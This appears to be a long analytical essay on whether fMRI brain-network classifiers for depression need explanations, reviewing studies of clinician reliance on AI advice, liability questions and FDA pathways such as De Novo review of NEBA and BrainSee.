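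Mesinovic and colleagues describe a well-known pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively and they had done well. If other hospitals treated asthma patients the same way, external validation would have confirmed the model's accuracy, but using it to decide who could go home would have endangered those patients. A readable model could have revealed the problem before anyone was hurt, as could a careful trial of the model in use. London's comparison with lithium therefore holds only for systems with evidence about patient outcomes. Researchers tested lithium by measuring whether people got better, whereas developers of brain-network classifiers have mostly measured agreement with existing diagnoses.

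Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam emphasize validation, as London does, but they criticize the explanation methods themselves. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), they argue that these methods can't justify a decision about an individual patient. A heat map on a chest X-ray shows which area influenced the model but not which feature of that area mattered. The doctor has to guess, and may assume that the model used the same feature a doctor would have. Ghassemi and her colleagues consider explanations more useful to developers and auditors, who can look for faults across many cases.

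Their argument applies even more strongly to connectomes, because Anna's psychiatrist can't judge a highlighted connection by eye, as a radiologist can judge a highlighted area of an X-ray. But a map that highlights the ventricles is useful to developers, because they then know to check for noise and head movement before they trust the model's accuracy.

The main reply to Ghassemi and colleagues is that validation describes patients in general, and a doctor still needs a way to notice when the model is wrong about a particular patient. Doctors do need this, but an explanation can provide it only if it is reliable for one person, and Bhat and colleagues found that most of what looked individual was common to everyone. A hospital could help Anna's psychiatrist more directly with a warning that Anna had moved more during the scan than the people in the training data, or that her score was so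 close to the cut-off that a second scan could change the result.

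## What clinicians need to understand, and when they rely on a model

A warning that Anna moved too much in the scanner helps only if her psychiatrist then gives the model's score less weight. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but to measure appropriate reliance they have to show clinicians some wrong advice and know the correct answers.

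The difference matters for accuracy. Suppose a model that gives yes-or-no diagnoses is right in a share *m* of cases. A doctor's final diagnosis agrees with it in a share *r* of the cases where it is right and a share *w* of the cases where it is wrong. The doctor's accuracy is then

accuracy = *m* × *r* + (1 − *m*) × (1 − *w*)

A psychiatrist who always agrees with a model that is right 68 percent of the time, like the better depression classifiers, will also be right 68 percent of the time. One who agrees with 95 percent of its correct answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones will be right 71 percent of the time. One who agrees with 90 percent of its correct answers but only 30 percent of its wrong ones will reach 84 percent. This last psychiatrist makes the most accurate diagnoses, even though they agree with the model least often and might report the least trust in it.

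Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, raises *w*. Explanations are supposed to lower *w*. Mesinovic and colleagues write that regulators' emphasis on explainable AI calls for a mechanistic understanding that clinicians can check against what they know. If clinicians can make that check, they should catch more of a model's errors when they see its reasons.

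### What clinicians ask for

Psychiatrists and psychologists mostly want accurate predictions about things that affect care. Fischer, Mann and colleagues (2025), in *AI for mental health*, interviewed eight clinicians and surveyed 45 others, mainly in Germany and Ireland. Of those surveyed, 73 percent rated predictions about suicide risk "very important" and 64 percent said the same of predictions about symptom severity. Only 16 percent gave that rating to diagrams showing how a patient's symptoms are connected. This gives reason to doubt that psychiatrists would value a map of 25 brain connections, although the survey didn't ask about brain networks.

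Doubt about accuracy was the most common barrier, chosen by 73 percent of respondents. The clinicians wanted accuracy of about 80 percent before they would trust a prediction. Fischer and colleagues call this an intuitive benchmark, because 44 percent of the respondents had no formal knowledge of AI. It is also a poor benchmark, because overall accuracy can be high even if a model misses every patient who has the disease.

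A 2019 report from the American Psychiatric Association set a better standard, requiring at least 80 percent for both sensitivity and specificity, according to *Challenges of implementing computer-aided diagnostic models for neuroimages in a clinical setting* (Leming, Bron and colleagues, 2023). The depression marker approved in Japan would meet neither requirement.

Dementia specialists sound more willing. In *Assessing the Views of Professionals, Patients, and Care Partners*, van Gils, Visser and colleagues (2021) surveyed 109 clinicians from European memory clinics, 60 of whom worked in neurology. About 81 percent said they would probably or certainly use a diagnostic computer tool. They wanted it to be accurate and easy to use, with clear information about its reliability. Their main worries were poor links to patient records and the loss of clinical observations that the tool had no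 place for. One geriatrician feared getting a result "of no use for me", such as a 64 percent chance of Alzheimer's disease. Anna's psychiatrist could say the same about her 0.63. Most respondents worked at university hospitals, so clinicians elsewhere may be less keen.

*Clinicians' practices and attitudes toward depression assessment* found that 43 percent of clinicians were interested in AI support, 33 percent were not, and 23 percent felt they knew too little to decide.

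Some clinicians say that explanations matter to them. The review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* describes a survey of 295 physicians at three hospitals in Taiwan, who were more inclined to use AI if they found its results understandable. But clinicians may want an explanation only occasionally. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, case by case, whether they wanted to see why a model had graded a brain tumour as it did. Twenty-three of them said yes in fewer than 30 percent of cases, and five never did. The neurosurgeons asked for explanations more often when they disagreed with the model.

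Radiologists have also found some explanations hard to use. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image-reading models. In one, radiologists reading prostate MRI rated every type of heat map poorly. In another, 27 ophthalmologists often misjudged how well they understood what a model was showing them, which is a reason not to rely on surveys alone.

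*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask before trusting an AI tool. They include which decision the tool changes, whether its developers studied patients like the clinician's own, and what happens when the tool is wrong. None of the seven is about how the model reached its output.

A one-page label for Anna's classifier could include answers to several of these questions. It would list how often the classifier missed depression and how often it flagged healthy people at hospitals not involved in building it. It would include warnings that the developers trained the classifier to separate depressed people from healthy ones, and that the classifier should not be used on scans with too much head movement. The label could also list the connections that contributed to the score. It could not include advice on what the psychiatrist should do next, because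 nobody has shown which treatment decision the score improves.

No survey appears to have asked psychiatrists what they would need to know about a score calculated from functional connectivity. Their views on symptom trackers or dementia software may not apply to a test that requires an extra scan and returns a number few have seen before.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

Explanations usually make clinicians trust a model more. Of the 33 studies in the Ud Din review that measured trust, 24 found an increase. But only six of the review's 51 studies explicitly tested safety, for example by checking whether clinicians accepted wrong outputs. Explanations improved safety in two of those six, reduced it in two, had no effect in one and had mixed effects in one. In one of the two studies where safety got worse, clinicians accepted the model's output in 86 percent of the cases it had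 been set up to get wrong. Both studies where safety improved used unusual designs, one meant to slow doctors down and the other presenting contrasting arguments.

The evidence is also weak. Of the 51 studies, 33 had ten or fewer clinicians, and only eight were about the brain. In *A Feature-Augmented Explainable Artificial Intelligence Model for Diagnosing Alzheimer's Disease*, five doctors judged explanations based on MRI and clinical data. The paper's reported "100% trust score" combines one doctor who trusted the model fully with four who trusted it conditionally and wanted further clarification.

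A recent experiment with radiologists is more favourable to explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone. The other three each saw advice from the language model GPT-4 in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group working alone. The other two formats brought no statistically significant gain in accuracy.

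How often the radiologists followed the advice depended on its format and on whether it was correct. The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

| Format of the advice | Followed when the diagnosis was right | Followed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 81 to 90 percent | 25 to 31 percent |
| Ranked list of five | 75 to 88 percent | 63 to 80 percent |
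| Step-by-step reasoning | 91 to 94 percent | 30 percent |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists find errors. The comparison with the ranked list supports this, but the comparison with the plain diagnosis does not, because radiologists accepted wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with the plain diagnosis. Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it did not. The advantage over the plain diagnosis remained after the team adjusted for this difference, but it was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong. The radiologists rated the three formats as similarly helpful, so their ratings would not have shown which one worked best.

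Jin and colleagues ran the experiment closest to brain-network diagnosis, though it used ordinary structural MRI. Neurosurgeons judged whether each of 25 tumours was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive type of glioma, or a lower-grade one. They answered first alone, then after seeing a model's prediction, and again after seeing a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction. Their average accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the prediction, then to 88.5 percent with the heat map, though the second increase was small enough to be due to chance. The model alone was 88 percent accurate.

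The published counts of 759 decisions also let readers calculate how often the surgeons agreed with the model when it was right and when it was wrong.

| What the surgeon had seen | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scan only | 86 percent | 44 percent |
| Scan and prediction | 91 percent | 53 percent |
| Scan, prediction and heat map | 92 percent | 52 percent |

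Seeing the prediction shifted surgeons towards the model's answer in both situations. Accuracy improved because the model was usually right, and the heat map barely helped them find its mistakes. The last column warrants caution because it rests on 89 decisions about only three scans, and the correct diagnosis for one of those scans is in doubt.

The surgeons' ratings of the heat maps did not reliably distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones either. They rated, from 0 to 10, how well a map matched their own judgement, and gave 3.1 to a map for one correct prediction and 4.1 to a map for one wrong prediction. Their trust in the model rose from 5.3 to 6.7 when they saw its accuracy figures, and was 6.6 after they had worked through the cases with explanations.

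Written explanations can be more persuasive than pictures. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with a heat map, a written explanation, both or neither. The written explanations led them to rely too much on the model's advice. Both together were the most useful, but explanations did harm when they and the advice were not equally correct, for example when a correct diagnosis came with a largely incorrect explanation.

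Wrong advice can mislead even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

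In an earlier and larger experiment, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect doctors from a biased model. They randomised 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states, who judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased model. Half the clinicians also saw image explanations.

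Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. The explanations recovered about two of the lost points, with an interval from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Most clinicians know that bone density doesn't cause pneumonia, so they could have used the explanations to notice the bias.

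Later work has mostly supported this result for heat maps, but the step-by-step text in the radiology experiment did better than a ranked list. In real clinics, doctors may also ignore good advice. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 45 physicians in an emergency department used a model with heat maps during their normal work. The model was highly accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Doctors who have a patient in front of them, other test results and little time may give a model less weight than volunteers in an online experiment do.

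### Showing how sure the model is

Telling the psychiatrist how certain the model is might work better than explaining its reasons. The classifier's probability looks like such a statement, but it is easy to misread. The Japanese group trained on subsets with equal numbers of patients and healthy people. Suppose that in a balanced group like that, 63 percent of the people who score 0.63 really have depression. Their odds of depression are 0.63/0.37, or 1.7. In a clinic where 30 percent of patients have depression, the same score means odds of

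1.7 × 0.30/0.70 = 0.73,

which is a probability of 42 percent. Where 10 percent have depression, it is 16 percent. Software that simply displayed "63 percent" would overstate the chance of illness in both clinics, and the psychiatrist would need to know the local prevalence to correct it.

Doctors may not use the confidence a model displays. In a randomised experiment, 220 American physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice that came with a stated confidence of 65 to 94 percent. The stated confidence had no significant effect on how useful they found the advice or how sure they were of their own diagnosis. Advice can also reassure doctors without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists sometimes became more or less confident without changing their grade for a mammogram. Their main reason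 was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

A stronger use of uncertainty is to withhold the model's answer when its uncertainty is high. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared ways for a model and physicians to share the work of finding a severe lung condition on chest X-rays. The model was often more accurate on cases the physicians were unsure about, and the physicians were more accurate where the model's uncertainty was high. Using the model first and sending its uncertain cases to physicians worked better than using either alone.

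A depression classifier could similarly return "no result" for scores between 0.4 and 0.6, or for scans with too much movement. This would help only if the classifier were clearly more accurate on the remaining patients, which its developers would have to test at new hospitals. Some patients would also have gone through a scan without getting a result.

### Why a connectome is hard to check

A doctor can sometimes check a model's output without knowing how the model works. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), six neurosurgeons rated heat maps for a model that graded brain tumours. They expected the maps to highlight the features inside the tumour that distinguish one grade from another, and could see whether the maps did so.

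Leming and colleagues make the same distinction between types of brain software. A person can check by eye whether a program has correctly outlined a tumour or detected bleeding, but a program that turns a whole image into a diagnosis generally gives them nothing to check. They describe a Pennsylvania hospital system where software moved CT scans with suspected bleeding to the front of the queue, cutting the median time to diagnosis from 512 minutes to 19. False alarms were tolerable because a radiologist would soon check the scan for blood.

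Anna's psychiatrist can't do this with a weak correlation between the left and right insula. The weakness isn't visible on the scan, because software calculates the correlation from hundreds of processed images. The psychiatrist could compare Anna's value with the range in healthy people, if the developer supplied one, but that would only confirm that the software had reported a low number. Measurements of a single connection also vary so much between scans that her value might be normal next week. Even if it stayed low, no examination of Anna could show that depression was the cause.

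An explanation can still be persuasive under these conditions. A brain image with the insula highlighted looks like evidence, and a psychiatrist who has read that the insula is involved in emotion can easily think of a reason it would matter in depression. Nearly every region has some published link to depression, so the psychiatrist could find a reason to believe most wrong explanations too. Written descriptions of connections, like the ones ConceptNeuro uses, may be even riskier than images if the overreliance found with chest X-rays carries over. The readers of those X-rays could at least compare the text with the image.

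Researchers could test this directly by showing psychiatrists case histories with classifier scores, some of them wrong, and attaching either the real explanation or one taken from another patient. If the psychiatrists found both equally convincing, the explanations would be adding confidence without helping anyone check the score. No one appears to have run this experiment with connectomes.

### Drugs and laboratory tests are opaque too

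Defenders of black-box models reply that doctors already rely on things they do not understand. London's example was lithium, and laboratory tests are at least as good an example. A psychiatrist who suspects that an underactive thyroid is causing Anna's low mood will order a blood test without knowing the chemistry behind it, and nobody considers that reckless.

The reply is right that doctors don't need to follow the calculation. But the psychiatrist has other reasons to believe the thyroid result. The laboratory regularly checks its machine with samples of known value, the report gives a normal range, and a repeat test should give a similar result. The psychiatrist also knows what an underactive thyroid does and how to treat it. Trials have shown that lithium helps patients, and doctors monitor its level in the blood and watch for side effects.

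Brain-network classifiers so far have little of the evidence that supports drugs and blood tests. Hospitals could check their scanners by scanning the same volunteers regularly, much as laboratories use control samples, and developers could publish normal ranges for each scanning protocol. Trials could test whether patients do better when clinicians use the classifier. If the measurements proved reliable and patients benefited, a psychiatrist would have good grounds for using a score even if nobody could explain it.

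A classifier's errors can also be harder to notice than a drug's failure. A patient whose antidepressant isn't working usually says so within weeks. But if the classifier wrongly labels Anna as depressed, her psychiatrist may never find out, because she may improve anyway or fail to improve for reasons unrelated to the label.

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* also compares AI models with drugs, but does so to argue that clinicians should keep evaluating the models throughout their use, as they do with drugs when they report side effects. It describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from visits by a priest. The problem was obvious once somebody looked inside the model, because everyone knows that priests visit the dying and that visiting habits can change. This is a good argument for using explanations to audit models, but it is weaker for connectomes,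 because an absurd correlation between two brain regions looks much like a sensible one.

### Who is responsible for a wrong score

*From Algorithm to Bedside* advises asking whether the vendor, hospital or clinician is accountable when a tool fails, and ideally settling this before anyone uses it. The law differs between countries, and courts have had few chances to apply it to diagnostic AI. But in negligence cases, they generally compare the doctor's actions with what a competent doctor would have done in the same situation.

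For now, that comparison makes it safer to ignore a brain-network score than to follow one against other evidence. Suppose Anna's interview doesn't support a diagnosis of depression, but her psychiatrist prescribes an antidepressant because of her score of 0.63, and the drug harms her. The psychiatrist would struggle to show that competent colleagues would have done the same, since hardly any of them use such scores. A psychiatrist who ignored the score and relied on the interview could point to ordinary practice.

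The balance would shift if professional guidelines recommended the test. Suppose a future classifier labels Anna as bipolar, but her psychiatrist diagnoses depression and prescribes an antidepressant, which triggers mania. Her record now shows that the psychiatrist overrode a warning. The interview may have justified the decision, but the psychiatrist could not examine the score to find a fault in it. Fear of this could lead doctors to follow scores they doubt, and so to accept a larger share of the model's wrong advice.

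Explanations would not necessarily protect clinicians legally. If the record says that the model relied on weak insula connectivity, a lawyer can ask about that too, and the psychiatrist can't say whether it was a good reason. The surgeons in the tumour experiment don't seem to have wanted explanations for legal protection. When Jin and colleagues asked why they would look at one, 18 chose building and calibrating their trust, and only one chose meeting legal requirements.

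A company that sells its software as support for the doctor's judgement leaves the doctor responsible for the final decision. That is reasonable for a tumour outline, which a radiologist can inspect and correct. For a connectome, it would be fairer to divide responsibility by what each party can check. The developer can check the stated accuracy, the hospital can check its scanner and protocol, and the psychiatrist can check that Anna is the kind of patient the test is for and that the result fits her history.

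A written record would help whichever way the law develops. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision, and documenting every override. Anna's psychiatrist could then show what the interview had suggested before the score was available.

### Training people to disagree with the model

Most psychiatrists have had little preparation for this. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 psychiatrists in China for *Understanding psychiatrist readiness for AI*. Of these, 108 had learned about AI from social media, 80 from conversations with colleagues, and 73 from the news. Fewer had learned about it from training programmes or academic papers. On a five-point scale, the average rating for understanding current AI was 2.9.

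In a survey by He and colleagues, psychiatrists who had received AI training expressed more trust in AI, with a median rating of 5 compared with 4 for the rest. But they were rating whether AI would become important in mental health care, not whether they could recognise a wrong output. Psychiatrists who were already enthusiastic about AI may also have been more likely to take a course. The researchers recommend more training, but their survey can't show whether it would improve diagnosis.

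Training may work better if it concentrates on AI errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Warning them that the AI could be wrong made them adopt less of its bias. The invented task kept prior knowledge from affecting the results, but doctors have such knowledge, so warnings could affect them differently.

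The mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions to make the system seem credible, and a vendor's demonstration that uses only successful cases could have the same effect. A course for Anna's psychiatrist should therefore include people whom the classifier got wrong, such as a healthy volunteer with a score of 0.8 and a severely depressed patient with a score of 0.3.

Hospitals could also require psychiatrists to write down a diagnosis before they see the score. They could then count how often the score changes a right answer into a wrong one. This may not prevent such changes, since the neurosurgeons gave their own answers first and still moved towards the model's errors. It could also reduce the benefit of good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on other diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a view, but had little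 effect afterwards.

Counting those changes is much harder in psychiatry than in tumour diagnosis. Pathologists had examined tissue from the tumours that the neurosurgeons graded, so the researchers could tell which grades were correct. No tissue sample can show whether Anna's psychiatrist is right to overrule a score, and two clinicians who interview the same patient often disagree about a diagnosis of depression. A hospital that wants to know whether its psychiatrists rely on the classifier appropriately would have to follow patients for months and have several clinicians review each diagnosis without seeing the score.

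## What the US regulator requires

Before a hospital can learn how its psychiatrists use a classifier, a company needs permission to sell it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants that permission, because it regulates medical software as well as drugs and equipment. If opacity were keeping brain-network classifiers off the market, we would expect the FDA's rules to require explanations that the models can't provide.

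The FDA asks software makers who want to avoid its review altogether to show doctors the basis for their software's recommendations, but software that analyses MRI scans can't avoid review.

### Why every MRI classifier counts as a device

In December 2016, Congress removed some software that advises doctors from the legal definition of a medical device. The agency's current reading of that law is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance it issued on January 29. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

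- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, certain test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
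- It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

FDA's advice on meeting the requirement for independent review covers complex and proprietary software, even though the requirement looks like a rule against black boxes. FDA recommends that a company state what the software is for, list its inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm. It also wants the software to point out anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data, and to base its recommendation on information "whose meaning is well understood by the intended user".

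Two of the FDA's examples show why software can remain a device. One program ranks depression treatments by comparing a patient's record with a database of clinical studies, but the doctor can't read the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient. Another suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but the doctor can't see which information it considered, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. Meeting that last objection would require an explanation of each individual output.

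An MRI classifier is ruled out before this test applies, because FDA counts MRI scans as medical images, and software that takes an image as input remains a device. Resting-state fMRI may also be excluded on a second ground, since FDA defines a pattern as repeated measurements of a signal, and a ten-minute recording of blood oxygen fits that description. An MRI classifier is therefore a device whether it is a linear model with 25 published weights or a secret graph neural network.

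A company might try to avoid this by splitting its software into two programs. The first, which FDA would review, would calculate the connectome. The second would turn the numbers into a diagnosis and claim the exemption. FDA does accept some device results as ordinary medical information, such as a radiology report that describes a lesion. But "well-understood and accepted sources" have to support the information's relevance to patient care, and nobody has established what a weak correlation between Anna's left and right insula means for her treatment. This is the only place in the guidance where the unexplained biology of the connectome would count against a company, and even here the company would face an FDA review, not a ban.

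Software that gives a single specific diagnosis, instead of a list of options, ordinarily fails the criterion about recommendations. FDA now says in its 2026 guidance that it will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation in March, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained that a program may suggest the only likely diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. They said that if it reaches a definitive diagnosis by analysing medical images, it remains a device that FDA intends to oversee.

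FDA's guidance is not binding, and the agency can revise it. It has issued two drafts and several final versions since 2017. But the exclusion of image analysis is part of the statute, so only Congress could remove it, although FDA could choose not to enforce it for some products.

A questionnaire program for Anna could therefore avoid FDA review partly by showing her psychiatrist how it reached its result. A brain-network classifier that did the same would still need review, and FDA would assess whether the evidence supported the company's claims.

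### Three ways through review

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Companies must follow general controls for devices in every class, such as registering with the agency, labelling the device truthfully and reporting injuries. Class II devices are usually subject to special controls too, which are requirements written for one type of device. Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding review, in which the company must provide evidence that its own device is safe and effective.

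A new type of device starts in class III automatically, even if it poses little risk. In an order to the maker of NEBA, a test for ADHD, FDA (2013) explained how a device can leave class III. The most common way is the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new questions about safety or effectiveness.

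If no predicate exists, the company can submit a De Novo request, which asks FDA to put the device in class I or II based on its risk. FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) set out the procedures and criteria. When FDA grants a request for a class II device, it writes the special controls, and later companies can use the device as a predicate. When FDA declines a request, the device stays in class III and the company can't sell it. FDA then advises the company to apply for premarket approval, or to collect the missing evidence and submit another De Novo request.

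The law gave FDA 120 days to decide on a De Novo request, but NEBA took 19 months from request to decision, and BrainSee, a dementia test, took 15. Those totals may include time the companies spent answering questions.

A company with a depression classifier like the one in Anna's case would probably need to file a De Novo request. The FDA already has a category for aids to psychiatric assessment, but federal regulations (eCFR, *Neurological Diagnostic Devices*) limit it to devices that use an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp.

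Developers of an autism classifier for children might have a shorter path. The category for autism aids covers any prescription device that helps to diagnose autism in children, and its definition doesn't specify what the device must measure. A company could therefore propose an existing autism aid as its predicate. But the special controls for that category refer to behavioural symptoms, so FDA might decide that a brain scan raises new questions and still require a De Novo request.

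### Changing a classifier after FDA has reviewed it

Developers usually want to improve a model once hospitals are using it, for example by retraining it on more patients, adding support for another scanner or changing the cut-off. They normally have to decide whether each change is important enough to need another submission.

A company can avoid some of those submissions with a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The company can then make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan.

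Such plans could be useful for brain-network classifiers because site effects could cause problems on any new scanner. A plan might let the company add a scanner after scanning a set number of travelling volunteers on it, applying a specified correction, and showing that sensitivity and specificity in local patients stay above stated limits. It could not let the company turn a test for depression into one that distinguishes depression from bipolar disorder, because that would be a new intended use.

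Advance agreement would also make it harder for the company to try many corrections and report only the best. But the company would have to know beforehand how large a loss of accuracy was acceptable, and few published studies have enough patients per site to measure such a loss. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists no authorised change plan for Cirrus, one of the resting-state fMRI products on the US market.

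### Brain-network maps for surgeons

FDA has cleared at least two products that calculate functional connectivity from resting-state fMRI. Both draw maps for surgeons and neither diagnoses anything.

Quicktome, from the Australian company Omniscient Neurotechnology, received clearance for this use on May 30, 2023. According to the decision documents republished by Innolitics, a consultancy, the software maps areas involved in movement, language and vision. Surgeons usually find these areas with task fMRI, in which the patient taps a finger or names objects in the scanner. Quicktome needs only a resting scan, so it could help patients who cannot do the tasks.

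Its predicate was StealthViz, a planning program from 2008 that handles task fMRI. The company compared resting-state maps with task maps to show that the change to resting scans was acceptable. Activity in the task maps fell within the boundaries of the resting-state maps for a range of settings, and clinicians rated the maps as comparable for planning operations and assessing patients afterwards. The FDA did not require a trial of whether patients did better.

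Sora Neuroscience then used Quicktome as the predicate for its own product, Cirrus. On June 6, the FDA cleared Cirrus, 66 days after receiving the application (FDA, 2025). Reynolds (2025), writing for the university where researchers developed the technology, describes it as a guide for operations to remove tumours or treat epilepsy. Cirrus's machine-learning algorithm scores how strongly each part of the brain belongs to a given network. Sora trained and first tested the algorithm on 48 adults, then tested it on another 692.

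Sora also compared the movement and language maps with maps from published studies of patients, and found average spatial correlations of 0.83 for movement and 0.79 for language. For the vision maps, the reference was task fMRI from 26 patients with brain tumours or epilepsy, and the average AUC was 0.84. To check a second make of scanner, Sora used scans of eight healthy people, each scanned at five sites with Siemens machines and three with GE machines. Maps of the same person from different makes of scanner were more alike than maps of different people.

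That comparison is adequate for deciding whether the software can map a patient's brain on a GE scanner, but it would not be adequate for a diagnosis. Two scans of Anna could resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's and still fall on different sides of a cut-off for depression.

The FDA's statement of Cirrus's intended use warns that maps of healthy people varied between scans when nothing about their brains should have changed. The software is therefore meant to supplement direct mapping, such as stimulating the brain during surgery, not replace it. Cirrus reached the market despite its unreliable measurements because a surgeon can check a doubtful map before cutting, whereas a psychiatrist has no comparable way to check a depression score.

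These clearances suggest that FDA does not distrust resting-state fMRI or machine learning as such. They also show that companies can get new products cleared by changing one thing at a time. StealthViz displayed task maps, Quicktome produced similar maps from resting scans, and Cirrus produced them with different software. A depression classifier could not be the next step, even if it used the same scan and correlations, because its intended use would be different.

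### An EEG test for ADHD

NEBA is a closer precedent because it helps with a psychiatric diagnosis. The FDA granted NEBA's De Novo request on July 15, 2013. The device records EEG from one electrode on the top of the head and calculates the ratio of slow theta waves to faster beta waves. It compares the ratio with cut-offs for the patient's age group, which is a far simpler method than any brain-network classifier.

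The FDA allows clinicians to use NEBA only for patients aged 6 to 17 and only after a clinical evaluation. The device's report depends on both the clinician's conclusion and the EEG ratio. If the clinician has diagnosed ADHD, the report supports the diagnosis when the ratio is high and strongly recommends testing for other conditions when it is low. If the clinician has ruled out ADHD, the result stays negative whatever the EEG shows.

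According to Innolitics' *NEBA SYSTEM*, the company's study recruited 364 consecutive patients, all children or adolescents, who came to 13 American clinics with concerns about attention or behaviour. This design avoided a common fault in research on brain-network classifiers, which is to compare patients with healthy volunteers. The analysis included the 275 patients who met the study's criteria and had complete recordings. A psychologist, a paediatrician and a child psychiatrist reviewed each file without seeing the EEG result and agreed on a diagnosis, which served as the reference standard.

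| Age group | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 11 | 79 percent | 97 percent |
| 12 to 17 | 89 percent | 87 percent |

The ratio's repeatability, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.83, compared with an average of 0.29 for single fMRI connections.

The accuracy figures describe the clinician and the EEG together, so the specificity is higher than the EEG would achieve alone. Suppose a clinician wrongly diagnoses ADHD in 40 percent of the children who don't have it, and the EEG ratio is high in 25 percent of them. If the two errors are unrelated and the combined test is positive only when both indicate ADHD, 10 percent of these children get a false positive. The combined specificity is then 90 percent, compared with 75 percent for the EEG alone.

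This may help explain why neurologists were much less enthusiastic about the measurement. The American Academy of Neurology (2016) warned that misdiagnosis could cause significant harm because the theta/beta ratio and another EEG measure, frontal beta power, had an "unacceptably high false-positive diagnostic rate". It advised clinicians to tell families that combining the two measures should not replace a standard evaluation. This is compatible with FDA's position, which set a similar limit on NEBA. But the academy's view gives companies little reason to expect that FDA authorisation will win over the profession.

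A doctor can understand NEBA's ratio of two types of brain wave in a minute, but the academy objected to its errors. Making a connectome classifier equally simple would still leave it open to the same objection.

The De Novo decision on NEBA opened a route for other companies. FDA's *TPLC* database lists one later clearance each for Ceribell and Prolira in the category that the decision created.

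### BrainSee and the evidence FDA accepted

BrainSee, made by the Californian company Darmiyan, predicts whether a patient with amnestic mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within five years. People with this condition have memory problems but can still manage daily life. The software combines age, sex and two cognitive scores with brain tissue volumes measured from a standard structural MRI scan. It doesn't use functional connectivity. It returns a number from 0 to 100, and a score above 50 means the patient looks more like past patients who developed dementia than those who did not.

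The FDA granted the De Novo request on January 11, 2024. Its decision summary, republished in Innolitics' *BrainSee*, describes a study of existing records from 198 patients at 27 North American sites.

| | BrainSee predicted dementia | BrainSee predicted no dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Developed dementia within five years | 86 | 32 |
| Did not develop dementia | 3 | 77 |

Sensitivity was therefore 86 out of 118, or 73 percent, and specificity was 77 out of 80, or 96 percent. The study's goal was more than 70 percent for each. Specificity was well above this, but the 95 percent interval for sensitivity extended below it, from 65 to 81 percent. The software would have had to identify 92 of the 118 patients, six more than it did, for the whole interval to be above 70 percent.

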